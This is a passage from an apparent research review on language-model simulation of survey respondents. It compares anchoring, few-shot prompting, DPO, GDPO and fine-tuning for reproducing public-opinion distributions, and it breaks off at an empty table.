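The correction works especially well for subgroups. Bang and colleagues had the models estimate the answers of twenty groups, defined by characteristics such as age, party and 2024 vote. Without examples, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as polling 27 people from the group. Using the poll's overall result as the estimate for every group was as accurate as polling 15. Anchoring the model's estimates on that result made them as accurate as polling 116 people, and putting the result in the prompt made them as accurate as polling 163. For Black respondents, the model with the overall result in its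 prompt was as accurate as polling 103 people, compared with the roughly 170 the poll interviews each week.

The formula predicted the gains from anchoring fairly well. For the eleven GPT and Claude models, whose errors for a group and for the whole population had correlations of 0.68 to 0.89, it predicted gains of 1.6- to 4.7-fold, and the measured gains were 1.9- to 4.9-fold. Models given the overall result in the prompt did even better than anchoring, so anchoring does not fully explain the gain from prompting. Not every model can use such a result. In a separate test on party groups, three small open models given the overall result were worth 3 to 9 respondents, while the result alone was worth 11.

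*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found the same kind of shared error across countries, using six models, 60 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and 12 countries. All the models shared 58% of the variance in the errors, and about two thirds of this shared part was the same in every country. Zerhoudi averaged the models' error on each answer over seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five, which reduced the mean error from 0.194 to 0.129. Corrections taken from unrelated questions instead raised the typical error to 0.246. The first correction needs real answers to the target question from other countries, which are harder to get than answers to other questions from the same survey.

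*SYN-DIGITS* (2026) uses simulated people to estimate how answers to different questions are related, then uses those relations to predict answers to a new question from real people's answers to other questions. This reduced the error in the predicted distributions by 46% to 57%, even though the simulated people reproduced individual answers poorly.

### Where the totals remain unreliable

Although the predictions are worth 23 respondents on average, some are far off. On the older surveys, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth more than 23 respondents on three out of four questions, but the worst tenth of the questions produced half of its total squared error. The average doesn't show whether a particular question belongs to that tenth, so Bang and colleagues advise against relying on a model for a single question when much depends on the answer. Checking whether several models agree doesn't solve this,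 because they tend to make the same errors.

The models also do worse on populations with less presence online. Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a sample of 79 respondents on OpinionQA's American questions, but only 17 on surveys from Africa and Latin America and 13 on GlobalOpinionQA. The gain from examples also varies. Showing the model real results from the same survey raised the equivalent sample size by more than a third, from 58 to 79, on 179 questions from eight other pollsters, but by only about a fifth on 815 older questions.

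The main results on examples therefore come from favourable conditions, with one American pollster around one election. But they held up on two further weekly polls that Bang and colleagues set aside until they had finalised their method. Showing the models results from the same survey increased their worth by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, and showing them the overall result increased their worth on subgroups by a factor of 3.7 to 9.8.

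### Matching totals without matching people

All these scores assess one question at a time, so they miss errors in how a person's answers relate to each other. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) illustrates this with questions about life satisfaction and happiness. Suppose 60% of people are satisfied with their lives and 60% are happy. A model that draws the two answers independently will make 24% of its respondents satisfied but unhappy, while the real figure might be 5%. Both 60% totals would still be correct. The error matters to anyone who wants to sort people into types or count those who hold two views at once.

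*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared whole simulated respondents with real ones. It used 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of voters. Six models simulated 100 respondents for each of many groups, such as women in their thirties, and the simulated respondents answered the questions one at a time in random order. Each prompt described the respondent and included up to three of that simulated respondent's earlier answers as examples. Because the model had generated these answers itself, they could keep a character consistent but added no new information about real people.

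For each real person, the researchers found the simulated respondent with the most similar set of answers and measured how far apart the two were. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how well the sample covers unusual people, and divided it by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person:

coverage gap = d₉₅(human to simulated) / d₉₅(human to other human)

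A second sample of real people scores 1, and higher values mean that the simulation leaves some people without a close counterpart.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Real totals plus links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Real totals, each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
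| Six language models, totals corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer independently, a method that ignores any connection between a person's views. This comparison favours the statistical methods, which had the real answers of the people in each group. The models' raw answers also missed the totals by a wide margin, so the study's title describes the last row, where the researchers had forced the totals to match. After that correction the models beat independent draws, which suggests their combinations of answers are partly accurate. They still did worse than a simple statistical model of how pairs of answers go together.

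The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B produced respondents close to typical people but missed unusual ones, while Qwen3.5 9B, on the ANES questions, produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Simulating 10,000 respondents per group instead of 100 didn't solve the problem, as the three models tested at that size still scored above 1.

Three random answers out of a possible 99 give a model little to be consistent with, so Kumagae and Kaneko also put all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers into the prompt. The gap narrowed for every model on both surveys, for example from 1.21 to 1.11 for Gemma 4 12B on the World Values Survey. But models clearly beat independent draws in only two of the twelve cases. Two larger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly better than independent draws on ANES and worse on the World Values Survey. The study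 did not include the strongest models of late 2026 or use real people's earlier answers as examples.

### Real answers from one person

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, used real answers to test Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, on American survey questions with two options. Giving the model one of a person's recorded answers improved its predictions in several comparisons, but it often overstated or understated the link between that answer and the one it was predicting. It predicted that 16% of men who described themselves as having traditional values would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, but 56% did in the survey. When the model filled in two later answers in sequence, reversing their order changed the simulated population in both cases tested, so its probabilities did not describe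 a single consistent population.

A model can get a high accuracy score while predicting little about how a particular person differs from the average. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. Across four datasets, the models' predictions explained only 2% to 11% of the variance in these deviations. Predicting the average answer for everyone scored better than the models in all four datasets.

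People's inconsistency explains only part of this. In one dataset, the same people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variance in their deviations was stable. Most of that stable part was specific to the question, like a person's unusual dislike of one food, and the model recovered about a tenth of it. On questions about policy support, the model recovered roughly a quarter, so political opinions may be easier to infer from a person's other answers than most other things.

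Evidence on whether richer information helps is mixed. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested simulations built from more than 500 answers per person and found that they varied too little from one person to the next. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) got better results with simulations built from people's own accounts of themselves, including two-hour interviews. Those simulations agreed more with the participants than with the underlying model's default answers, and reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Ahn and colleagues point out that this comparison used the answers themselves, not their deviations from the average, so predicting the average answers well would also raise the score.

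Improving a model's predictions of individuals can make its overall distribution of answers less accurate. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans from their demographic details and party. Rewriting the prompt as a formal survey record made Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions match individuals' answers about federal oversight of vaccine safety more closely, but moved its overall distribution further from the real one. The other two models did not show this trade-off. Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in models they fine-tuned on survey data. Models that saw a simulated person's earlier answers reproduced the links between answers better than models that answered each question separately, but matched the overall distribution less closely in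 11 of 12 settings.

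## How do few-shot prompts compare with fine-tuning on the same task?

The most direct comparison is by Yao and colleagues (2024), who gave prompted and fine-tuned models the same task and scored them in the same way. The fine-tuned models reproduced a country's mix of opinions far more closely. But the margin overstates prompting's disadvantage, because each prompt held at most five random answers while the training data held thousands, possibly including answers to the test questions. The study is more informative about how fine-tuning methods differ, especially about why preference-based training drifts towards the majority view.

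### Controllable opinion generation

Yao and colleagues call their task *controllable opinion generation*. A model reads a question, states a belief by choosing one of the survey's answers, and then writes a reply that supports it. Asked about the European Union's work on climate change, it might choose "somewhat good" and then praise the Union's emissions targets. Each reply should fit the stated belief (controllability), and over many conversations each belief should come up as often as it does in the country's survey (fidelity).

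The data came from GlobalOpinionQA, with separate sets for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. Because GPT-3.5 wrote all the replies, a model that does well has learned both how common each opinion is in a country and how GPT-3.5 imitates the speech of people who hold it.

Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, and Pythia-2.8B. They compared SFT, DPO and their own method, *Group Distributional Preference Optimization* (GDPO), with few-shot prompts. Another baseline also put the examples in the training prompts. It was inspired by Group Preference Optimization, which trains a model to predict a group's preferences from a few examples. They only prompted GPT-4o and did not train it.

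The main score is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the distribution of beliefs the model states and the survey's distribution. Another language model judged whether each reply matched the belief stated before it. Yao and colleagues also used embeddings to compare each reply with a reference reply for the same belief. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference replies, so this score partly measures how much a model sounds like GPT-3.5.

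### The American scores

| Method | Model | Examples in the prompt | Trained on American data | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | GPT-4o | 5 | No | 0.528 |
| Few-shot prompt | Pythia-2.8B | 5 | No | 0.477 |
| DPO | Pythia-2.8B | None | Yes | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning on few-shot prompts | Pythia-2.8B | 5 | Yes | 0.134 |
| SFT | Pythia-2.8B | None | Yes | 0.122 |
| GDPO | Pythia-2.8B | None | Yes | 0.068 |

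GPT-4o scored worse than Pythia with the same kind of prompt, although it is a far more capable model. This suggests that the score measures something other than knowledge of American opinion. In Meister and colleagues' benchmark, the older GPT-4 estimated the answers of American groups fairly well when it stated percentages.

Adding five examples to the training prompts did not help, as the distance was 0.134 with them and 0.122 without. This is unsurprising if the model is trained on one country's data, because it already learns the format and the country from training, and such examples can convey little else.

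The prompted GPT-4o was the worst at matching the population, but its replies fitted their stated beliefs more often than those of two of the fine-tuned models. The judge found a fit in 54.9% of GPT-4o's replies, compared with 47.1% after SFT and 46.9% after DPO. GPT-4o is much larger than Pythia, so the result doesn't show that prompting itself gives better control. All three figures are low for a task that requires only a reply consistent with a belief stated in a few words.

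### How DPO turns a majority into near-unanimity

DPO's score is nearly three times that of SFT, and its loss function explains why. For a prompt x with a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ(βh)

h = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. h is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the preferred reply against the rejected one, so it starts at zero. The constant β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its starting point, and Yao and colleagues set it to 0.1.

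One yes-or-no question in their data split 71.26% to 28.74% in favour of "yes". If the training pairs prefer "yes" and "no" in those proportions, the average loss is

−0.7126 log σ(βh) − 0.2874 log σ(−βh)

where h now refers to "yes" against "no". The loss is smallest when σ(βh) equals 0.7126, which means that βh = log(0.7126/0.2874) = 0.908. Dividing by 0.1 gives h = 9.08, and e^9.08 is about 8,800. At the optimum, then, DPO multiplies the odds of "yes" by roughly 8,800. A model that began with even odds would end up saying "yes" 99.99% of the time.

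The DPO loss fits σ(βh) to the 71% in the data, where h is the change in the model's log-odds of saying "yes", rather than fitting the model's own probability of saying "yes". Because β is 0.1, the log-odds have to change ten times as much as they would without it. In general, DPO multiplies the odds of "yes" by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the share of pairs that prefer "yes".

| β | Factor on the odds of "yes" | Share of "yes" from an even start | Share of "yes" from a start at 71.26% |
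|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 52.3% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 71.3% | 86.0% |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 86.0% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 8,800 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With β = 1, DPO reproduces the public's split, but only if the model initially gives each answer equal probability. If earlier training has already matched the model to the public's split, as SFT tries to do, DPO pushes it past that split at every value of β, though only slightly when β is very large. The usual sequence of SFT followed by DPO is therefore a poor way to reproduce public opinion.

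Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that the optimal probability of an answer is proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β), both for DPO and for the older method with a separate reward model. They note that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the public's preferences, p, to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80-20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

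When a question has more than two answers, the result also depends on how the rejected answer is chosen. On Pew's climate question, 56% of Americans chose "somewhat good" and 24% "somewhat bad". If the rejected answer is picked at random from the remaining options, as in Yao and colleagues' data, the optimum multiplies the odds of "somewhat good" over "somewhat bad" by (0.56/0.24)^10, or about 4,800. If the rejected answer instead comes from a randomly chosen person who disagreed, popular answers are also rejected more often. The factor then falls to (0.76/0.44)^10, or about 240, so this pairing weakens the drift towards the majority but is far from removing it.

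These are the endpoints of unlimited training with a perfectly flexible model. Real training stops earlier. On the American data, DPO probably stopped well short of full collapse, where the model always gives the majority answer. Its average distance was 0.352, while a fully collapsed model would have a distance of 0.52 on the climate question alone.

Lowering β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, would not help. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that without this penalty, a model trained to maximise the reward expresses only the majority opinion. Some penalty is necessary, but the standard one has the wrong form for matching preferences. The paper proposes a replacement, under which the optimal model gives each answer the probability implied by the reward model.

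Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to β, which controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers remain. Their method, *Soft Preference Learning*, controls variety with a separate constant, α, so the optimum becomes proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the starting point no longer has much effect on the yes-or-no question, which comes out at 71.3% from an even start and 73.1% from a start at the true share.

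In tests on general chat with a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the method worked best at settings between ordinary DPO and α = 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data is one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the training set, and much of that disagreement may be due to carelessness or chance. If so, exaggerating the majority preference removes errors, as taking a vote would. This is a reasonable defence of DPO for ordinary assistant training, but a weak one for opinion surveys, where the researcher wants to reproduce the disagreement.

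### Learning the belief and the reply separately

GDPO avoids the conflict by training the belief and the reply with different losses. Yao and colleagues start from the idea that people's beliefs shape which replies they prefer. The probability of a reply y is then a sum over beliefs b:

π(y | x) = Σ π(b | x) π(y | b, x)

The first factor is how often the model states each belief, and the second is what it writes after stating it. A *calibration loss* acts on the first factor. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's distribution of beliefs and the survey's, and is zero only when they match. On the yes-or-no question, a model that outputs "yes" 71.26% of the time cannot reduce this loss any further, whatever the value of β.

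The DPO loss for the second factor uses prompts that already contain the belief, "yes" or "no", and the preferred reply is always the one that supports it. The pairs no longer contradict one another, because the belief now indicates which kind of person is answering. DPO still pushes the model towards near-certainty, but this is harmless here because a reply should always agree with the belief stated before it.

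The task needs both losses. Calibration alone can give the beliefs the right frequencies (fidelity), but it doesn't make the text after "no" argue for "no" (controllability). The belief-conditioned DPO loss alone trains the model to produce that agreement, but it contains no information about how many people hold each belief, so the mix of opinions stays where it was or drifts as a side effect of the other changes.

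This design explains GDPO's advantage over DPO but not its advantage over SFT (0.068 against 0.122), because SFT also has its optimum at the true shares if the labels in its training data occur in the survey's proportions. One likely cause is that SFT has to estimate the shares from sampled labels, while GDPO's calibration loss uses the percentages directly. In SFT, the label also makes up only a few tokens of each training item, so most of the loss comes from the wording of the reply.

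GDPO's drawback is that every reply in its training data needs a belief label, which ordinary preference data lack (*What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, 2026). The paper mentions a successor that replaces the belief tokens with steering tokens and the DPO term with a loss based on KTO, a method that learns from single replies marked as good or bad instead of pairs. Labels are easy to get for survey questions, because the answer options supply them, but for free conversation someone would first have to decide what the possible beliefs are.

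### Five random answers against thousands of training items

The study's main weakness is the content of its prompts. Five answers to randomly chosen questions reveal almost nothing about how a country divides on a new question, whereas the American training sets for fine-tuning held 14,321 and 176,905 items. The study therefore compares fine-tuning on a country's opinions with prompts that showed the model little more than the answer format.

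The prompts did not list the permitted answers either, so some unknown part of the 0.528 is a penalty for invalid labels, such as GPT-4o's "Yes" on the climate question. Listing the answers and naming the country would have added one line each to the prompt.

Yao and colleagues also do not say whether they kept the test questions out of training. If the same questions appear in both, even in different wording, a model can score well by remembering how often each label followed each question. The smaller American set has about 30 items per question if they are spread evenly over its 469 questions. By a rough calculation, counting 30 randomly drawn labels for a five-answer question and predicting those shares would typically give a distance of 0.12 to 0.15 from the truth, depending on the logarithm base. SFT's 0.122 and the 0.134 for fine-tuning on few-shot prompts lie in or next to that range.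 With the larger set, counting would reduce the distance to about 0.04. Memorisation alone could therefore explain the scores, although the match does not prove that the models memorised the shares.

GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, always taking the most likely next token, so its stated beliefs could vary only with the examples and the wording of the question. A higher temperature alone would probably have changed little, even though the target is a distribution. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tried several ways to widen the spread of GPT-4o's answers to questions from the World Values Survey. Ziaei measured spread as the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of real people's, so 1 is ideal.

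| How GPT-4o answered | Spread | Wasserstein distance | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer for each persona | 0.61 | 0.63 | 51.2% |
| Told to answer as a random member of the matching population, temperature 1 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 45.2% |
| Stated a distribution, from which a program drew the answer | 1.34 | 0.57 | 39.5% |

Raising the temperature and asking for a random person's answer left the distance from the real distribution unchanged. Asking for a distribution reduced it, although the answers were then too spread out. When GPT-4o was asked whether a man may be justified in beating his wife, its ordinary answers had no spread, and drawing from its stated distribution raised the spread to 1.02. The larger handicap in the 2024 comparison was thus the requirement to give one belief at a time. A few-shot prompt could have asked for percentages, a program could have drawn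 a belief from them, and the model could then have written the reply. This would have kept the task the same while using the prompt for what it does well. It would also have divided the work as GDPO does.

The synthetic replies are another problem. In one that Yao and colleagues print, the label is "Yes" but the text contradicts it. Such errors train a fine-tuned model to give replies that don't match the beliefs, and they can also mislead a prompted model, whose examples come from the same data. They may explain part of the low consistency scores. Running the judge on GPT-3.5's own replies would have shown what score a model could get by imitating them perfectly.

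The choice of models also limits what can be concluded about prompting from the scores. GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B are small pretrained models that were already old in 2024, and both are weak at using examples. Fine-tuning such models takes little compute and helps them a great deal. The study did not fine-tune GPT-4o, so it did not compare prompting with fine-tuning on the same capable model.

### What happens on questions outside the training data

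Later experiments that separate training from test questions show smaller and less reliable gains. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 2,088 questions from GlobalOpinionQA into 730 for training, 167 for validation and 1,191 for testing, keeping all countries' answers to a question in the same set. One method they compared fine-tunes a model directly on the survey shares, with a Kullback-Leibler loss on its first-token probabilities. This is similar to the calibration half of GDPO. The table gives Jensen-Shannon distances on the test questions.

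| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the country | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Fine-tuning on survey shares | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Averaging many simulated perspectives | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

In Wu and colleagues' study, fine-tuning beat a plain prompt on three models and did much worse on the fourth. Even its best score, 0.217 (lower is better), is well above the 0.068 to 0.134 that GDPO, SFT and fine-tuning on few-shot prompts reached in Yao and colleagues' study. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Wu and colleagues' models had to cover 131 countries at once, which is harder than learning one, and the studies may use different logarithm bases. But a gap like this is expected if familiar questions greatly improved the earlier scores.

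The last row shows a prompting method that uses no survey answers. A model describes demographic groups in the country, writes several different perspectives for each group, and predicts an answer distribution from each perspective. The method then averages these predictions. It did better than fine-tuning on every model except Mistral. Using only one perspective per group made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate, raising its distance from 0.211 to 0.314 on countries with public data on individual respondents. A more elaborate prompting procedure can therefore make up for a lot of missing training, but it requires many more calls to the model. None of these prompts contained examples of real answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much such examples would have improved the results.

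Ziaei's main experiment used newer models to compare SFT and DPO on unseen questions. The models received a roughly 60-word description of a World Values Survey respondent and predicted that person's answer. They were trained on 15 questions and tested on six others, in twelve countries. For DPO, the preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one was a different answer someone else had given to the same question.

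| Model | Exact answers | Wasserstein distance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, no survey training | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| After SFT | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| After DPO | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| After training with a reward for common answers | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Tulu 3 70B, no survey training | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After DPO | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |

DPO narrowed the answers more than SFT did, in line with the theory. Sampling at temperature 1 widened them only slightly, raising Tulu's spread from 0.50 to 0.51 and Qwen's from 0.62 to 0.65. But DPO also brought the answers closer to the real distribution, and on Qwen it seems to have done so more than SFT. That ranking is the reverse of the one in Yao and colleagues' results, but it could be due to chance, because the test had only six questions and the uncertainty ranges for the two distances overlap widely.

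The two findings are compatible. Before training, Qwen often put its answers in the wrong part of the scale. It predicted the exact answer to a question about homosexuality 9.9% of the time, and DPO raised this to 47.6%. Moving a whole group of answers to roughly the right place can reduce the distance by more than the loss of spread increases it. DPO's majority bias therefore does the most damage to a model that already has the shares about right, and may do little harm to one that starts badly wrong. The gain in accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because always giving the most common answer to each question would score 52.6%.

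The fourth row of the table shows the majority problem in a different kind of training. Ziaei rewarded Qwen for each sampled answer in proportion to how many real people in the same country had given it, relative to the most common answer. Although this reward used the true shares, a model maximizes it by always giving the most common answer, and the spread fell to 0.21. For a model to reproduce a survey's percentages, the training objective must not only include them but also reach its best value when the model's answers match them, as the losses of SFT and GDPO do.

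### Few-shot prompts in a rerun

Neither of those studies put examples of opinions in the prompt, but Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) did in *A-IPO*. They reran SFT, DPO, GDPO and prompts with three examples on the same two small models, and added their own method, which infers the intention behind a prompt. They built a new set of conversations from the American questions in GlobalOpinionQA, this time with replies by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 judged how often the replies expressed the intended opinion.

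| Method | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.8% | 12.1% |
| Three examples | 51.3% | 14.4% |
| SFT | 49.0% | 19.6% |
| DPO | 70.1% | 24.8% |
| GDPO | 70.7% | 26.5% |
| A-IPO | 77.8% | 37.9% |

DPO and GDPO performed almost equally well in the rerun by Wang and colleagues, whereas the original study found a large gap. The results differ because Wang and colleagues always marked the country's most common answer as the preferred one, so a model that collapses onto the majority answer scores well. The rerun doesn't measure how well a model matches a distribution of opinions, so it doesn't weaken the case for using GDPO for that purpose. It does suggest that GDPO has little advantage over DPO when the target is a single position.

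On the small models, three examples added only 0.5 and 2.3 points to the share of replies that expressed the intended opinion, while DPO added 19.3 and 12.7. The prompted GPT-4o's advantage in consistency in the original 2024 study therefore probably came from its general ability to write coherent replies, not from the examples. SFT's advantage over prompting was less clear. It beat the three examples by about five points on Pythia but fell slightly behind them on GPT-2 Large, and a judge who compared whole replies with the reference replies preferred the few-shot model's more often, 43.5% of the time against 36.8%.

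Pythia has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large, but it expressed the intended opinion far less often under every method. Differences between models of this size and age evidently depend as much on details of the set-up as on the steering method.

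## Does fine-tuning on survey answers beat showing them in the prompt?

Fine-tuning beats prompting by a wide margin when a researcher has results for thousands of survey questions and wants to predict how groups will answer new ones. With answers from only about a hundred people, fine-tuning adds little to a detailed prompt. These findings come from different models and surveys, so it is still uncertain how much data fine-tuning needs to improve on prompting.

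### Thousands of questions

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset for training models to predict the opinions of American groups that differ in characteristics such as region, income and ideology. It has 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Including the test questions, it has about 70,000 opinion distributions.

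During training, the model reads a description of a group and a question, and assigns a probability to each answer. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the group's real distribution from the model's. An answer that 30% of the group choose and the model gives a probability of 1% adds 1.47 to the loss, while one that 1% choose and the model gives 30% adds −0.05. The loss therefore heavily penalises giving a common answer too little probability, which counteracts the model's tendency to put nearly all the probability on one option.

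For the few-shot prompts, Suh and colleagues took the five training questions most similar to the new one and showed what share of the group had actually chosen each answer, as Meister and colleagues had done. Both methods could draw on the same survey results, although each prompt held only five of them. The test covered 22 groups and two sets of questions that were not in the training data: about 500 from OpinionQA and 133 from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. The table gives Wasserstein distances, so lower is better.

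| Questions and method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, group described | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| OpinionQA, description and five examples | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| OpinionQA, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| GSS, group described | 0.206 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.160 |
| GSS, description and five examples | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.182 |
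| GSS, fine-tuned | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

Giving every answer an equal share scores 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the GSS. A second sample of real people scores about 0.03 on both.

Fine-tuning reduced the distance from the real answers by 32% to 42% compared with the better of the two prompts for the same model. The smallest fine-tuned model was more accurate than the prompted 70B model, which is ten times its size. The gains were about as large on the GSS as on Pew's questions, so the models had learned more than one pollster's style. Suh and colleagues report that predictions also improved for groups left out of the training data. But the best fine-tuned model was still about three times as far from the real answers as a second sample of people would be.

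The few-shot scores probably understate what examples can do. Adding examples made all four models less accurate on OpinionQA, but usually helped in Meister and colleagues' benchmark. With examples, the OpinionQA models had to write out percentages in a fixed format, which small Llama models often failed to do in Meister and colleagues' benchmark. Without examples, the researchers seem to have read the answer from the token probabilities, so the two rows also differ in how the answers were obtained. The models are also old, and stronger ones make better use of survey results in a prompt.

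Fine-tuning on SubPOP improved all four models, whereas Wu and colleagues made one of their four models much worse by training on 730 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. SubPOP has more than four times as many questions and covers a single country. Either difference could explain the more reliable gains.

### About a hundred respondents

Few research teams have thousands of questions to train on. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, tested fine-tuning on a much smaller scale with the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They wanted to know whether simulated respondents could help a survey team choose among draft questions, for example by identifying those that nearly everyone would answer the same way.

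Bafna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 simulate each of the 1,271 people who took the survey in 2025. Each prompt contained one person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, followed by the questions for 2026. They registered the predictions before the 2026 survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results. They call the unmodified model "zero-shot", but its prompts contained far more real answers than most few-shot prompts do.

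Two other versions of GPT-4.1 received the same prompts after fine-tuning on 85 respondents, with 15 more for validation. One version was trained on respondents to the 2025 survey and the other on respondents to the 2024 survey. In each training item, the model saw most of a person's answers and learned to produce the remaining 28 or 32, for a total of roughly 2,500 target answers. The experiment shows what a little training adds to a prompt that already contains 258 answers, but not how well the fine-tuned models would do without those answers.

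The main test used 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey or had a new answer scale. The researchers ranked them by average answer, by variance and by the difference between pairs of groups. They then compared each ranking with the one from the 1,161 people who took the 2026 survey, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Ranking | Unmodified GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned on 2025 | Fine-tuned on 2024 | Two halves of the real sample |
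|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Fine-tuning did not improve the ranking by average answer and hardly changed most of the group rankings. The exception was the difference between conservatives and liberals, where the model trained on 2024 data reached 0.54. But the one trained on 2025 data reached only 0.11, and two random halves of the real respondents agreed with each other at only 0.35, so the 0.54 may well be luck.

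The clearest benefit of fine-tuning was more varied answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance rose from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 among real people. Fine-tuning also improved the ranking of questions by variance, but this improvement loses statistical significance if any one of four questions is removed. Using the variance of the most similarly worded question from 2025 gives a correlation of 0.43 without any model.

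The added variety did not reliably bring the simulated answers closer to the real ones. A statistical test distinguished the two sets of answers on 20 of the 22 questions for the unmodified model, and on 21 and 22 for the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning cut the gap between the distributions by about half for a question about how hard it would be to find an equivalent home, but widened it for a question about how many neighbours people know by name.

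Ten of the 22 questions had been part of the 2024 survey, so the model trained on that year's data may have seen real answers to them. Bafna and colleagues found much the same pattern when they left those ten out. They also tried six questions that the 2025 survey had asked in identical words. In all three versions of the model, every simulated person whose prompt included an earlier answer repeated it.

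The prompts describe individuals, but the results show accuracy only for the population and its subgroups, because different people took the survey in 2026.

### Earlier answers to the same question

When a survey repeats its questions, researchers can also use people's answers from earlier years. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) used such answers to predict how each new respondent would answer the same question, based on characteristics such as age, race, education, occupation and income. It covered 37 questions from the 2022 GSS, mostly about opinions, and 46 health questions from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey (NHIS).

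Each few-shot prompt contained the profiles of earlier respondents and their answers to the question being asked, with 20 respondents for the GSS and 15 for the NHIS. The examples for a given question were the same for every target respondent. Wei and Zhu also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on answers from earlier years of both surveys (2000 to 2021 for the GSS and 2000 to 2016 for the NHIS), but they do not give the number of training items. As a third approach, they trained conventional statistical models on earlier survey answers.

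They did not want to replace the survey, so they used the predictions only to make its estimates more precise. Let Y be a person's real answer and f(X) the answer predicted from the person's characteristics X. The estimate of the population average is then

estimate = average of f(X) in the census file + average of (Y − f(X)) in the survey

The census file comes from the American Community Survey and has more than three million records with people's characteristics but not their opinions. If the predictions are ten points too high on average, the first term is ten points too high and the second subtracts ten. What remains uncertain is the part of the answers that the predictions fail to explain. For a well-scaled predictor that explains a share R² of the variance, a survey of n people becomes as precise as one of about

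n / (1 − R²)

An R² of 0.10 has the same effect as making a survey about 11% larger. The table gives the average gains for estimates of population averages.

| Source of the predictions | Health questions (NHIS) | Opinion questions (GSS) |
|---|---|---|
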